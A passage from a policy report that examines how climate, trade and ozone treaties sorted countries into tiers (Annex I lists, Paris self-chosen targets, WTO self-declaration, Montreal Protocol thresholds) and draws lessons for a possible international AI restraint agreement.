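The narrower claim that no country has ever graduated into Annex I is correct. Malta and Cyprus moved because they had joined the European Union, whose other members were already on the list. No country has joined Annex II since 1992. The parties have also never moved a country against its will, but Turkey and Kazakhstan show that a country's own consent was not enough, because in practice a move also needed the agreement of nearly all the other parties.

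### Russia's request for regular reviews

On 24 May 2011, six days after Cyprus and the EU signed their letter, Russia proposed adding one sentence to Article 4.2(f). The sentence would provide for further reviews of the lists "on a periodic basis", at intervals set by the Conference of the Parties, until the convention had achieved its objective. In the UNFCCC document containing the proposal, Russia argued that countries' economies and technology had changed since 1992 and were still changing, and that periodic review was the fairest way to share the obligations.

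Russia's proposal kept the requirement that the party concerned approve a change to its listing, so a review could have recommended that South Korea join Annex I, and South Korea could have declined. The proposal was harder to enact than a change to the lists, because an amendment to an article of the convention takes effect only after three-fourths of all parties have formally accepted it, and then only for those that have.

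Governments debated Russia's proposal to amend the Convention at Doha on 30 November 2012. *Deep divide over Russia's proposal to amend Convention*, by Chee, is the fullest account of the debate. It was written for the Third World Network, an advocacy group sympathetic to developing countries. Russia told the meeting that governments had never meant the annexes to be "cast in iron forever". Supporters and opponents of the proposal then spoke in turn.

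| Country | Position at Doha |
|---|---|
| China | Against. Existing procedures already allow governments to add and delete names |
| India | Against. The lists reflect historical responsibility, and little has changed since they were made |
| Saudi Arabia | Against. Two decades of change cannot compare with 150 years of emissions |
| Singapore | Against. Developed countries must take the lead, and there was little time to discuss the matter |
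| Turkey | For. Its own removal from Annex II had been slow and difficult |
| United States | For. Several of the largest economies and emitters, and of the richest countries, are outside Annex I |
| Australia | For. Regular review would keep the convention in touch with reality |

China was right about the law and could cite the recent examples of Malta and Turkey. (Chee reports that China also cited the addition of Belarus to Annex I, but Belarus had been on the list since 1992 and had asked for a Kyoto target.) Turkey replied that it would have left Annex II much sooner if the procedure had been efficient. Saudi Arabia took the same history as proof that countries could both join and leave the lists. Turkey had the stronger argument, since it had needed four years to get half of what it asked for. China's examples also involved countries that wanted to move, so they had no bearing on rich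 or high-emitting countries that did not.

Other objections concerned timing. Governments had just begun negotiating what became the 2015 Paris Agreement, and India, Iran and Saudi Arabia did not want to argue about the lists at the same time. India added that developing countries had already pledged larger emission cuts than developed ones without any change to the annexes. Canada thought the timing was good and pointed out that the proposal would not compel any country to move. The American delegate said the annexes might survive in the new system without mattering much for emission cuts, which is roughly what happened.

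A year later in Warsaw, China called a review of the annexes "very dangerous" because it would erode the convention's foundation. Russia said it was surprised, and the United States spoke openly of graduating some parties. Countries outside Annex I feared even a voluntary review more because of their interests and their view of fairness than because of procedure.

After the Paris Agreement, Russia stopped pressing its proposal. At Marrakesh in 2016 it told the other parties that the proposal was still relevant but suggested holding the item in abeyance, which meant keeping it on the agenda without discussing it (Zhu, 2016, *Proposals on decision-making process and UNFCCC amendments referred to COP 23*). Nobody objected. More than fifteen years after Russia submitted it, the proposal is still listed as "held in abeyance" under item 15(a) of the UNFCCC's *Agenda as adopted* (2026) for the Antalya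 conference.

Regular reviews might not have achieved much even if Russia had won. A neighbouring clause, Article 4.2(d), already requires the parties to review whether the Annex I commitments on emissions are adequate, first in 1995, again by the end of 1998, and then at regular intervals until they meet the convention's objective. The 1995 review led to the Kyoto Protocol. The second has never taken place, because developing countries wanted it to examine whether Annex I countries had carried out their commitments, while developed countries wanted to discuss whether the commitments were strong enough. It is also on the 2026 agenda in abeyance, as item 16. An AI restraint agreement that reviewed its tiers every two years could stall in the same way, unless it also specified what would happen to a country's tier if the reviewers failed to agree.

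## Why exempt countries defended the division

Singapore had an obvious reason to oppose regular reviews of the lists, which would have drawn attention to its high income. Most other countries outside Annex I were too poor for anyone to propose moving them, and they stood to gain if richer members of their group cut emissions. Yet for two decades they mostly sided with those richer members. Some political scientists think this was partly because the lists gave the exempt countries a new common interest.

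### How a list can create a common interest

Castro and colleagues use the term "constructed peer group" for countries that a treaty has grouped together. The small island states, by contrast, formed their own alliance over a danger they all face. Members of a constructed group may still grow closer as their delegates keep meeting and come to trust one another. They may also settle on a position among themselves before they face the other side, much as party members choose a candidate in a primary election, and this leaves less room for compromise later. If membership brings an exemption or money, they also share an interest in protecting that benefit.

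The labels caught on among people at the talks. In 2009 the Indian climate activist Leela Raina wrote an article advising against dating "an Annex I guy", on the grounds that such men would not commit and refused to finance dinners.

### Who supported whom before Copenhagen

To test the idea, Castro and colleagues studied the talks from the Bali conference of December 2007 to the Copenhagen conference of December 2009. They went through the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's reports on about 90 days of meetings and recorded each time one delegation supported another's statement. They then chose nine prominent speakers, with the EU, the United States and Russia representing Annex I. The other six were China, India, Saudi Arabia, Tuvalu, the African Group and the Alliance of Small Island States. They calculated the share of each speaker's statements that each of 173 countries and coalitions had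 supported.

Open support was rare. On average, a country backed 0.42 per cent of American statements and 0.95 per cent of Chinese ones. In the January 2012 version of the study, after adjusting for characteristics such as income, emissions and how often a country spoke, being in Annex I made a statistically significant difference to support for seven of the nine speakers. The exceptions were the United States and Saudi Arabia. Annex I countries backed Russia about 4 percentage points more often than other countries did and the EU 0.6 points more often, but backed China and India about half a point less often.

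Such comparisons can mislead when few countries in one group resemble those in the other. Liechtenstein, for example, is very different from Liberia. Castro and colleagues therefore matched each country with those in the other group that were most like it in income, emissions, education and vulnerability to climate change. The estimated differences grew, to 5.4 points more support for Russia and 2.9 points less for India. But only five of the nine differences were now statistically significant, two of them by a lenient standard.

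The matched sample had about 39 countries and coalitions, and only seven or eight were in Annex I because the EU spoke for its member states. The large Russian figure is also fragile, since 135 of the 155 countries and coalitions in that regression never supported Russia. Castro and colleagues again concluded in the 2014 journal version that the split had widened the divide between rich and developing countries. They could not tell whether trust, separate meetings or the exemption was responsible.

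### Agreements and disagreements from 1995 to 2013

Castro and Kammerer (2021), in *The institutionalization of a cleavage*, tried to separate these causes using a much longer record. Four coders read the Bulletin's summaries from 1995 to 2013 and marked each interaction between two countries or coalitions as cooperative or conflictual. In November 1999, for example, the EU suggested that more countries should limit their emissions after Kyoto's first period, and China and India answered that Annex I countries had the main responsibility. The coders marked China and India as each opposing the EU and as agreeing with each other. They recorded 62,097 interactions, 84 per cent of them cooperative.

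The statistical model estimated how likely two countries were to cooperate in an interaction, given their income, emissions per head, population, political freedom, trade, region, shared coalitions and past dealings. Two countries on the same side of the division were 7 to 27 per cent more likely to cooperate than two countries on opposite sides, depending on the group and the subject.

The table converts the fuller model's coefficients into odds, the chance of cooperation divided by the chance of conflict. Each figure compares a pair on the same side with a pair on opposite sides when both pairs are discussing the same subject.

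| Pair of countries | Odds when discussing emission cuts | Odds on other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Both outside Annex I | 12 times higher | 2.4 times higher |
| Both in Annex I | 2.2 times higher | 1.6 times higher |

A twelvefold increase in the odds of cooperation is less dramatic than it sounds, because most interactions were cooperative anyway. It would raise a 70 per cent chance to about 97 per cent. Even so, the exempt countries were most united on their exemption, although they differed more from one another than the Annex I countries did. The Annex I countries were not as united on emission cuts. The EU led a group that wanted binding targets, while the United States led another that wanted to abolish them or extend them to large polluters in the developing world.

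Castro and Kammerer found that the unity did not increase over the years, as it should have if growing trust among delegates had caused it. They therefore attribute the split mainly to material incentives and less to group identity.

The evidence against identity as an explanation is weaker than the evidence for incentives. The exempt countries had long worked together in the Group of 77, the main coalition of developing countries at the UN, and an identity fully formed by 1995 would not have grown afterwards. When Castro and Kammerer adjusted for membership of that coalition, the figure of 2.4 in the table fell to 1.8. But the additional unity on emission cuts hardly changed, which supports their explanation.

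A bigger weakness is that the poorest countries hardly appear in the data. China and Saudi Arabia each react to another country in more than 2,200 interactions, compared with five for Liberia and three each for Burundi and Madagascar. The Bulletin also did not attribute statements in closed meetings, where much of the bargaining took place. The study therefore mostly covers large emitters, oil exporters and organised coalitions, and it can only suggest why a poor country went along with them.

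### Why a poor country might protect a rich one

Castro and Kammerer think exempt countries feared that if one of them changed its status, the others would come under pressure to follow. A poor country could be right to worry about this. Suppose a rich exempt country is about to graduate into Annex I. The poor country would gain 1 unit from the rich country's emission cuts, but would lose 30 units if its own exemption ended. If the rich country's graduation adds 5 percentage points to the chance that the poor country will have to graduate later, the poor country's expected loss is 5 per cent of 30, or 1.5 units. This is more than it would gain, so it should resist.

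In general, a country resists another country's graduation when the added chance of its own graduation, multiplied by what it would lose by graduating, exceeds what it would gain from the other country's cuts. In this example, it should resist if the added chance is above one in thirty. The table shows variations on the example, again with invented figures.

| Who graduates | Gain to the poor country | Added chance of its own graduation | Expected cost | Response |
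|---|---|---|---|---|
| A small rich country, after political pressure | 1 | 5% | 1.5 | Resist |
| The same country, for a reason that could not apply to the poor one | 1 | 1% | 0.3 | Accept |
| A very large emitter, after political pressure | 4 | 5% | 1.5 | Accept |

Malta and Cyprus resemble the second row, since no African government had to fear a precedent based on joining the EU. Kazakhstan was closer to the first row. *The politicization of the climate* (Castro and Kammerer 2017), an earlier version of their study, reports that developing countries were wary of Kazakhstan's request because it was much more like them than the European countries that had moved before. The third row fits less well, since China's neighbours in the lower tier did not press it to graduate. Perhaps they expected much greater pressure on themselves once China had graduated, or they valued its support on other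 matters.

One remedy, on this calculation, is to reduce the added chance. Castro and colleagues proposed that if incentives were the cause, negotiators should attach privileges to a country's characteristics instead of to a fixed list, with automatic rules for graduation. A poor country would then know that Singapore's move had no bearing on its own position. If group loyalty were the cause, they thought working groups that cross the division might help more. In the Environmental Integrity Group, which already existed, Switzerland and Liechtenstein sat with South Korea and Mexico.

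In an AI restraint agreement, the gain could be far larger than in the climate example. A government convinced that another country's training run might kill its own citizens would want that run stopped, even at the risk of losing its own exemption. If it thought the danger was exaggerated, it would reason as in the first row and side with the country whose capability was growing. Whether exempt countries would accept one of them moving up may therefore depend heavily on whether they believe the warnings.

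### A regime that stops learning

If treaty members defend their categories regardless of changes outside the treaty, new facts stop affecting the negotiations. Depledge (2006) called this "ossification" in *The Opposite of Learning*. An ossifying regime cannot process new information, lets few new ideas circulate and does not build understanding or trust among its negotiators. Depledge saw signs of this in the then-recent history of the climate talks, although some learning continued, especially outside the formal process.

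The north-south division was only one of the causes. Depledge also listed the complexity of the process, poor conditions for communication, onerous decision rules, deliberate obstruction, the absence of the United States and weak implementation. The exempt countries had little control over the last two. Almost all the specific commitments then in force applied to Annex I countries, and Depledge's proposed remedy began with progress on implementation at home.

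The record of spoken support in the negotiations only partly fits this diagnosis. Castro and Kammerer found that countries became slightly more likely over the years to return one another's cooperation, both within the groups and across the division. Negotiators may have been learning to work together even while the lists stayed the same.

### The case for keeping the lists

Defenders of the lists would say that the division reflected the relevant facts. When the convention opened for signature, Annex I countries had less than a quarter of the world's people but had produced most of the recorded carbon dioxide emissions to date. They had accepted in writing that they should take the lead and that developing countries' efforts would depend on their help. On this reading, the treaty set the order in which countries would act, and nobody could fairly ask developing countries to start before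 Annex I countries had done their part.

The first group had not done so. Governments agreed in 1995 that the existing Annex I commitments were inadequate. Two years later American senators themselves described the convention as "not yet fully implemented". In 2001 the largest emitter of all turned down its Kyoto target, and in 2006 Depledge still counted weak implementation among the regime's problems. (A country that missed the original aim of returning to 1990 levels had broken a promise more than a law.)

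The defenders therefore saw a proposal to reclassify other countries as an attempt to shift obligations onto them. Moving South Korea into Annex I would have given it duties without making any existing member cut more. The suspicion had some basis, since one of the two main camps within Annex I did want to abolish its obligations or extend them to others.

Exempt countries also argued from emissions per person. When George W. Bush complained in 2001 that the Kyoto Protocol exempted "major population centers such as China and India", the Centre for Science and Environment, an Indian research and campaigning institute, replied in *Look who's talking!* that these centres contributed insignificantly to the problem. It added that the complaint came from the president of the world's most polluting country. The Japan Times' *Bush ignores experts on climate change* (2001) put the American share of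 carbon dioxide emissions at 25 per cent.

This argument is strong for India. It is weaker for China, which was the second-largest emitter, as Bush (2001) noted in *Press Release on Global Climate Change*. It hardly applies to Qatar, a rich, high-emitting country that kept its exemption because it was in the same category as countries that deserved one.

### The Senate vote and the American refusal

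Even before the Kyoto conference began, it was clear that the exemption could keep the United States out of a new agreement. The U.S. Senate's *S. Res. 98* (1997), usually called the Byrd-Hagel resolution after its two main sponsors, advised against signing any agreement with new emission limits for Annex I countries unless developing countries also took on "new specific scheduled commitments" in the same period. It also advised against signing any agreement that would seriously harm the American economy. Senators approved the resolution on 25 July 1997, and the U.S. Senate's *Roll Call Vote 105th Congress* (1997) records 95 votes in favour, none against and five senators not voting.

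The resolution had no legal force, but a treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators voting, so the result left Kyoto with little hope of ratification. The Clinton administration signed the protocol anyway. In March 2001 Bush rejected it, writing in the White House's *Text of a Letter from the President to Senators Hagel, Helms, Craig* (2001) that it exempted "80 percent of the world" and would seriously harm the economy.

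The senators had a serious argument. They expected developing countries' emissions to pass those of the United States and other OECD members as early as 2015, and they called the exemption "environmentally flawed". A limit that applies to only some countries can also lead factories to move to the others. John Kerry and Barbara Boxer, who wanted action on climate change, voted in favour, so the objection did not come only from supporters of the oil industry.

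The Heritage Foundation's *Senate's Byrd-Hagel Resolution Should Guide Global Warming Discussion in Copenhagen* goes further, claiming that the United States never ratified Kyoto because the protocol violated the resolution. That is probably too simple, because the clause on economic harm would still have applied even if China and India had accepted targets. In the same letter, Bush also opposed mandatory carbon dioxide limits for American power plants, citing high energy prices, the country's dependence on coal and incomplete science. None of these reasons would have changed if China had joined Annex I, so the exempt countries could reasonably doubt that giving up their exemption would have brought the United States in.

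The resolution also gave poor countries grounds to fear a precedent. The senators counted 129 developing country parties, including South Korea, and asked for scheduled commitments from the group without suggesting that its richest members go first. They did not ask for cuts as deep as those of Annex I. But a government in Bangladesh or Zambia that read the text would have had little reason to think that graduation would stop with South Korea.

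### How far the evidence separates principle from self-interest

The two studies show fairly convincingly that exempt countries behaved as a bloc, and that similarities in income or current emissions do not fully explain why. They give much weaker evidence that self-interest was the motive. Delegations that sincerely believed rich countries must act first would also have been most united on emission cuts, because that is where the principle applies.

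Neither study controlled for emissions since 1850, although the defenders' main argument was about historical responsibility. Countries on the two sides of the division differ greatly in their past emissions, which may explain some of the apparent effect of the lists. Castro and Kammerer calculated that, to make the result for exempt countries statistically insignificant, a missing factor would have to explain at least 11.7 per cent of the remaining variation both in who was exempt and in who cooperated. They thought a factor that strong unlikely, but historical emissions are among the better candidates.

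For India, principle and interest supported the same position throughout, so no record of its votes or speeches could show which mattered more. Cases where the two conflict are more informative. Developing countries opposed even a voluntary target for Argentina. Historical responsibility is a reason not to force a target on Argentina, but it is no reason to stop Argentina from volunteering for one. Fear of setting a precedent explains their opposition much better.

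Saudi Arabia and India both appealed to history at Doha. Over the longer period, by Castro and Kammerer's count, about 28 per cent of Saudi Arabia's recorded reactions to other countries were conflictual, compared with 14 per cent of India's. As an oil exporter, Saudi Arabia had more to lose from any climate treaty, whatever its own tier, so its economic interests probably explain part of the gap.

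Countries without an exemption also engaged in conflict, though, and the figure for both the EU and the United States was about 24 per cent. Campaigners have given mock "Fossil of the Day" awards for holding up the talks to countries on both sides. Winners at the 2015 Paris conference included Saudi Arabia, Venezuela, the EU, Japan and the United States, according to *Obstruction in the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change* (2025).

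## Letting each country choose its own duties

Governments eventually brought the exempt countries into the effort to cut emissions without reclassifying any of them. Under the Paris Agreement, each government chooses its own emissions target. This is a form of self-declaration, in which countries choose their own duties or tier. Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO), which sets the rules for most international trade, choose their tier by declaring whether they are developing countries.

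The 1992 convention already allowed a little self-selection. Article 4.8 mentions nine kinds of developing country with special needs, including small islands, landlocked countries and countries that depend heavily on fossil fuels. *Multi-layered differentiation in the climate regime* (2023) points out that the convention defines none of the nine, so a country joins a group by claiming to belong to it, provided other countries accept the claim. Little depended on these claims, since the article deals only with assistance.

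### From Durban to Lima

At Copenhagen in 2009, China, India and several other developing countries voluntarily pledged to control their emissions. In Durban two years later, governments decided to negotiate a new agreement by 2015 that would be "applicable to all Parties". Their decision left out the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities, largely because they disagreed about what it meant, according to Rajamani's *Differentiation in a 2015 Climate Agreement* (2015).

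India held out over the legal form until the last night. Todd Stern, the chief American climate negotiator from 2009 to 2016, described the solution in Climate One's *Going to Paris* (2014). In a huddle on the conference floor, delegates added "an agreed outcome with legal force" to the list of possible results. The phrase was vague enough to allow an agreement that was only partly binding.

Stern thought governments could no longer bargain over one another's targets because dozens of countries would now have to take part. The Kyoto targets had come mainly from a three-way negotiation between the United States, Japan and the EU. In *The New Climate Negotiations*, Stern (2013) suggested that each country set its own commitment and submit it six months early, so that other governments and the public could criticise it. New Zealand proposed a matching legal design, in which the contents of each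 country's pledge would not be binding, and Stern backed it (Taipei Times, 2014).

In *Testimony of Special Envoy for Climate Change Todd D. Stern*, Stern (2015) gave the Senate the two American arguments for leaving targets non-binding. Binding targets would keep many countries from joining, and those that did join would promise less for fear of missing them. The first argument was clearly right about the United States itself, which would not accept binding targets for developed countries alone. The second is plausible but hard to test, and a government that fears embarrassment may set a low voluntary target too.

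Early publication of pledges was meant to prevent low targets, but governments weakened it before the Paris conference. At Lima in 2014, the like-minded developing countries, which included China, India and Saudi Arabia, rejected any international assessment of developing countries' pledges. Ott, Obergassel and colleagues (2014) report in *Climate policy* that governments replaced a draft list of information countries had to provide with a shorter list of what they "may include". Nobody would assess individual pledges, and the secretariat would add up their combined effect only a month before Paris.

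### Annexes with thresholds to cross

Self-chosen targets were one of several alternatives to the 1992 lists. Before Kyoto, American negotiators proposed a new annex for developing countries willing to take on targets. They also proposed an "evolution" of duties, under which emission limits would eventually apply automatically to countries that met agreed criteria. According to a declassified document in the National Security Archive, most other countries thought both ideas went beyond the Berlin Mandate, which had ruled out new commitments for non-Annex I countries.

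Durban removed that obstacle, and Stern raised the idea of annexes with thresholds, so that a country would move up when it crossed one. In 2015 Rajamani still listed a version of this as an option, with criteria such as emissions or income per head and a formal graduation process. Brazil proposed a looser arrangement of concentric circles, with Annex I countries in the middle under absolute targets for their whole economies. Other countries would start further out with softer kinds of target and move inwards over time.

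Threshold annexes probably failed because they required governments to agree on the thresholds. Each government could have worked out roughly when a proposed threshold would apply to it, and any country with a few allies could have blocked the proposal. The large emerging economies also preferred the existing division. India's environment minister, Prakash Javadekar, said at the Paris conference that there was "no question of diluting these principles" (Climate Central, 2015).

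The Americans could also get most of what they wanted without this fight, because they objected mainly to fixed categories and a system of self-chosen targets had no categories. The U.S. State Department's *Climate Change Communications Package* (2015), in its talking points for embassies, called national targets a "self-differentiated structure" that protected everyone's real interests. China and India could accept the same structure because it did not require them to admit that they had graduated from the developing-country group.

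### What Paris gained and gave up

More countries took part once each could choose its own target. By October 2015 more than 150 countries, over 100 of them developing, had announced targets. *The future of the Paris climate regime* (Stern 2018) estimates that Kyoto's targets had covered less than 30 per cent of world emissions. By 2023 every party to the convention except Iran, Libya and Yemen had joined the Paris Agreement.

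In exchange, governments gave up binding targets. Under Article 4, each party must prepare and publish a target and pursue domestic measures aimed at meeting it, but it is not legally required to meet it. Each party must submit a new target every five years, which should go further than the last, but the committee that reviews compliance cannot punish anyone. In the final hours of the conference, the American delegation noticed that, under the text, developed countries "shall" lead with economy-wide cuts. It insisted on "should", and the secretariat read out the change as a technical correction.

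Kyoto's binding targets did not always constrain countries either, and Canada withdrew when it was about to miss its target. But the duties that remain under Paris are light, and governments do not always fulfill even those. Most missed the February 2025 deadline for submitting their third round of targets. Later that year, the UN Environment Programme estimated that even if countries fulfilled every pledge, the world would still warm by 2.3 to 2.5 °C this century, above the agreed limit of well below 2 °C.

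Self-declaration also spread from targets to reporting. The Paris Agreement has one reporting system for all countries, with flexibility for "those developing country Parties that need it in the light of their capacities". Stern took this to mean that flexibility would depend on a country's capacity, not its category. But under the rules governments adopted in Katowice in December 2018, each developing country decides for itself whether it needs flexibility. It must explain its difficulty and say when it expects to overcome it, but expert reviewers may not question the decision.

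Any party can also leave on a year's notice. The United States withdrew from the Paris Agreement in November 2020, rejoined in February 2021 and withdrew again on 27 January 2026. On 7 January 2026 President Trump ordered withdrawal from the 1992 convention as well. Under Article 25 of the convention, a withdrawal takes effect no sooner than a year after the UN receives notice, so the United States was still a party during the Antalya conference and will remain one until January 2027 at the earliest.

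### Where the old division survived

The Paris Agreement does not mention the annexes, but it still refers to developed and developing countries without defining either term. How much this matters depends on the subject.

| Subject | Who decides a country's duty | What remains of the division |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions targets | The country itself | Developed countries "should" take the lead |
| Reporting | Common rules | Developing countries may claim flexibility |
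| Finance | The treaty | Developed countries must pay, and others may |

Under Article 9.1, developed countries "shall" provide finance to developing ones, "in continuation of their existing obligations under the Convention". Those obligations apply to the countries listed in Annex II, so that 1992 list still determines who has to pay. Article 9.2 encourages other parties to provide support voluntarily. The text sets no amount for any country.

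Rich countries had wanted more than encouragement at Lima. They asked that every country "in a position to do so" support poorer ones, but got only a sentence that "recognises complementary support by other Parties". Voluntary support has sometimes followed. In 2023 the United Arab Emirates, a non-Annex I country, gave money to a new fund for climate damage. The gift drew attention to China, which did not contribute, according to Carbon Brief's *China Briefing 14 December 2023* (2023).

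The quarrel grew sharper in 2024, when governments had to replace an old goal of $100 billion a year. Switzerland and Canada proposed two threshold rules for new donors, which the news outlet ICT set out:

1. A country would have to pay if it was among the ten largest annual emitters and had a national income above about $22,000 per head, adjusted for purchasing power.
2. It would also have to pay if its cumulative carbon emissions exceeded 250 tonnes per head and its income exceeded $40,000 per head.

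According to ICT, the first rule would have covered Saudi Arabia and South Korea but not China, whose income was close to the threshold. The second could cover small, rich countries that are never among the top ten emitters. Together, the rules handle the problem of Barbados and China better than an income test alone. They also show why exempt countries distrust thresholds, since a small change in the first rule's income threshold would have decided whether the world's largest emitter had to pay.

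### The Baku goal and China's position

COP29, the conference in Baku, adopted neither rule. On 24 November 2024 it set a goal of at least $300 billion a year for developing countries by 2035, "with developed country Parties taking the lead". It separately called on "all actors" to raise total finance from public and private sources to at least $1.3 trillion a year by then. It also encouraged developing countries to contribute "on a voluntary basis" and affirmed that none of this affected any party's "development or recipient status".

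That last assurance allowed a country to pay without moving up a tier. The decision also widened the base of contributors without requiring any new donor to identify itself. It let governments count all climate finance from multilateral development banks towards the $300 billion, including the part backed by capital from China and other developing shareholders. Under the $100 billion goal, they had counted only the share attributable to developed countries.

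Many developing countries were angry about the amount. S&P Global reported that Kenya's climate envoy, Ali Mohammed, had called an earlier draft unacceptable. India's delegate denounced the final decision as an optical illusion. The goal is collective, so no country owes a particular share of it.

China objects more to being obliged to pay than to paying. In 2015 it pledged $3.1 billion in climate finance for other developing countries. By late 2024 its officials put the total since 2016 at 177 billion yuan, or nearly $25 billion, according to *China must now lead global warming fight, UN climate chief says* (2024), a news report. That is about $3 billion a year, or 1 per cent of the Baku goal. Germany's climate envoy, Jennifer Morgan, welcomed the effort but said it was unclear which flows China was counting and how good the finance was. A formal duty would bring common accounting rules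 but also set the precedent that exempt countries fear.

*After Belem rebuilding Rio*, a policy brief from the French development institute FERDI, proposes adding contributors whose incomes match those of the historical donors and whose responsibility for emissions is significant. It also proposes gradually removing the richest and highest-emitting recipients, which would leave more money for the poorest even if the budget did not grow. The second change might be easier to negotiate, since the countries removed would not have to agree to pay anything.

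### Finance at Belém and Antalya

At the next two conferences, developing countries tried to define the existing donors' duty more precisely. At Belém in 2025, a group that included China asked for an agenda item on finance from rich countries. The conference adopted its agenda without one, according to Carbon Brief's *China Briefing 13 November 2025* (2025). It later created a two-year work programme on climate finance that covers Article 9.1.

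At COP31, which opened in Antalya on 9 November 2026, Bangladesh's environment minister, Abdul Awal Mintoo, wanted the rich countries responsible for emissions to accept an obligation to pay. "That contribution was not obligatory on anybody," he said of the finance goal in Xinhua's *COP31 delegates call for urgent climate finance, justice for developing nations* (2026). This overstates the law, since Article 9.1 obliges developed countries to provide some finance, but it is nearly right in practice because no government has been assigned a share that it could fail to provide.

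The conference closed on 22 November without an overall decision. The immediate cause was that the EU, the UK and several vulnerable countries rejected the proposed "Antalya pact" because it lacked a clear reference to curbing fossil fuels, according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026). Chatterjee and Kung, who blame the EU for the collapse, report that many developing countries would have accepted the pact despite its weakness on finance.

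Contributor status was therefore a background grievance at Antalya and did not decide the outcome. The open dispute over money was about how much the existing donors would give, including a proposed $120 billion a year for adaptation that negotiators dropped from the final draft. *COP31 draft sidesteps fossil fuels as climate finance divides persist* (Deng, 2026), a report in China's state-run Global Times, does describe Chinese experts objecting to "attempts to shift climate responsibilities". Governments adopted a decision on the finance work programme, but the same countries still have the duty to pay. If the United States completes its withdrawal from the convention, that group will lose the member that, by Beynon's calculations, should provide at least 40 per cent of the money.

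### Choosing a tier at the World Trade Organization

The WTO has no definition of a developing country. A member announces that it is one and can then claim "special and differential treatment", which includes longer deadlines, smaller tariff cuts and more room for subsidies. About two-thirds of members have done so. Other members may challenge a claim, and countries that join late must negotiate their terms. When China joined in 2001, it agreed to cap certain farm subsidies at 8.5 per cent of the value of production, between the 5 per cent allowed to developed members and the usual 10 per cent for developing ones.

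In 2019 the United States proposed ending special treatment in future negotiations for any WTO member that belonged to the OECD or was joining it, belonged to the G20 group of large economies, had a high income by the World Bank's definition, or accounted for at least 0.5 per cent of world goods trade. The plan went no further because China, India and others opposed it and the WTO makes such decisions by consensus.

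Pressure from outside the WTO's rules achieved more. In July 2019 Trump threatened to stop treating some self-declared developing countries as developing, and set a 90-day deadline. South Korea announced that October, just after the deadline, that it would not seek special treatment in future negotiations. Brazil had made a similar promise in March, in return for American support for its bid to join the OECD. Singapore also gave up new claims to special treatment that year. All three could do this without a vote. That is an advantage over the climate convention, under which Kazakhstan asked to be added to Annex I but could not get onto it.

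China followed on 23 September 2025, almost 24 years after it joined the WTO. Premier Li Qiang said in New York that China would not seek new special and differential treatment in current or future WTO negotiations. The concession was limited, because China kept its status as a developing country and the special terms it had under existing agreements. China also accepted no test that could later disqualify India or Indonesia, so other developing countries had little reason to oppose the move.

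WTO members have also made self-declaration more binding. Under the Trade Facilitation Agreement, which simplifies customs procedures and has been in force since 2017, each developing country sorts the required measures into three groups: those it will apply at once, those it will apply after a delay, and those for which it needs both a delay and outside help. It chooses the dates itself, but must then meet them or ask for more time. Every country must eventually apply the same measures, so one that chooses late dates only postpones its duties.

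### When one defector is enough

If one country chooses a weak emissions target, other countries' cuts still limit warming, so the Paris Agreement is defensible even though its pledges are too small. But a single country could make an AI restraint agreement meant to prevent a catastrophe fail, and that risk grows with the number of capable countries.

Suppose ten countries can train the most advanced models and each has a 95 per cent chance of keeping its promise. If each had promised an equal cut in emissions, the world could expect 95 per cent of the total promised reduction. If each had promised not to build the dangerous system, the chance that all ten would keep their promises would be 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60 per cent. With thirty capable countries, it would be about 21 per cent. These figures are invented and assume that each country acts independently, but one government's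 defection would probably make others more likely to follow.

Self-declaration would make this worse, because countries could defect without breaking a promise. A government that sincerely thought the danger exaggerated could declare a cap on training compute well above what its companies planned to use. Its rivals would have to match the higher cap or fall behind, so the least worried of the leading countries would in effect set the limit for all. Copying the Katowice rule would be just as damaging, because a country could claim flexibility over inspection and no inspector could question the claim.

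The American argument for Paris still has some force for AI. If the leading governments refuse a common cap, voluntary limits may be the only option, and public pledges by two or three of them could slow a race while they negotiate something stronger. But near-universal membership would be a poor measure of such an arrangement's success, because most members have no large training run to give up.

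For other duties, a country that chose to do little would cause limited harm. Governments could choose how much money or how many inspectors to contribute, which domestic laws would enforce the cap, and whether to accept stricter inspection than their tier requires. They could also declare their own chips and data centres as a starting point for inspectors, provided the inspectors could look for undeclared ones. A country that was catching up could volunteer for heavier duties, as South Korea and China did in trade. But if Scher and colleagues are right that, without global enforcement, the next country could catch up within a couple of years, the other members could not wait 24 years for it to volunteer.

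## Thresholds and end dates in other treaties

Other treaties have used two devices that depend less on a country's consent than self-declaration or the climate lists do. One is a threshold rule that sorts countries into tiers. The other is a date on which the lighter duties end for every country still in the lighter tier. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, under which governments phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, has both. Its threshold stopped sorting countries after a few years, and the lighter duties ended mostly because of the dates.

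### Article 5 of the Montreal Protocol

The ozone layer shields the earth's surface from ultraviolet light. Governments first restricted chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators and air conditioners, and halons, used in fire extinguishers. The Ozone Secretariat's *Article 5* sets out the protocol's rule for developing countries.

1. The country must be a developing country, a term the protocol leaves undefined.
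2. Its consumption of CFCs and halons had to be below 0.3 kg per head a year, either when it joined or at some later time before 1 January 1999. Consumption means production plus imports minus exports, with each chemical weighted by the damage it does to ozone.
3. A country that met both conditions could delay the protocol's cuts by ten years. In the meantime it could not consume more than 0.3 kg per head.

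In 1990 governments added the Multilateral Fund, which pays developing countries' extra costs of complying. Article 5 links these countries' duties to this money, much as the climate convention does. If a country cannot comply because the support has fallen short, it may notify the secretariat. Nobody can then start the non-compliance procedure against it until the parties have considered its case.

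For CFCs, the ten-year delay became fourteen years. In 1990 governments set 2000 as the end date for developed countries, which gave the others until 2010. Two years later they brought the developed countries' date forward to 1996, as the consolidated text of the *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) shows, but the others' deadline still followed the older schedule and stayed at 2010.

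### Twelve countries that changed groups

At their first meeting, in 1989, the parties to the Montreal Protocol drew up a list of developing countries that included China. In 1992 they took note of advice to consider future applications one by one rather than adopt criteria for them, according to the UN Environment Programme's *Report of the Thirty-Fifth Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (2023). To be in the lower tier, a country therefore had to be on the list and meet a consumption test.

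The test changed some countries' status early on. In 1993 the parties classified certain developing countries as outside Article 5 and returned others to it, according to the title of one decision in the Ozone Secretariat's *Decisions on definitions and classification*. Later changes followed applications from the countries themselves.

| Direction | Country and year of decision |
|---|---|
| Into Article 5 | Georgia (1996), Moldova, South Africa and Brunei (1997), Kyrgyzstan (2000), Armenia (2002), Turkmenistan (2004) |
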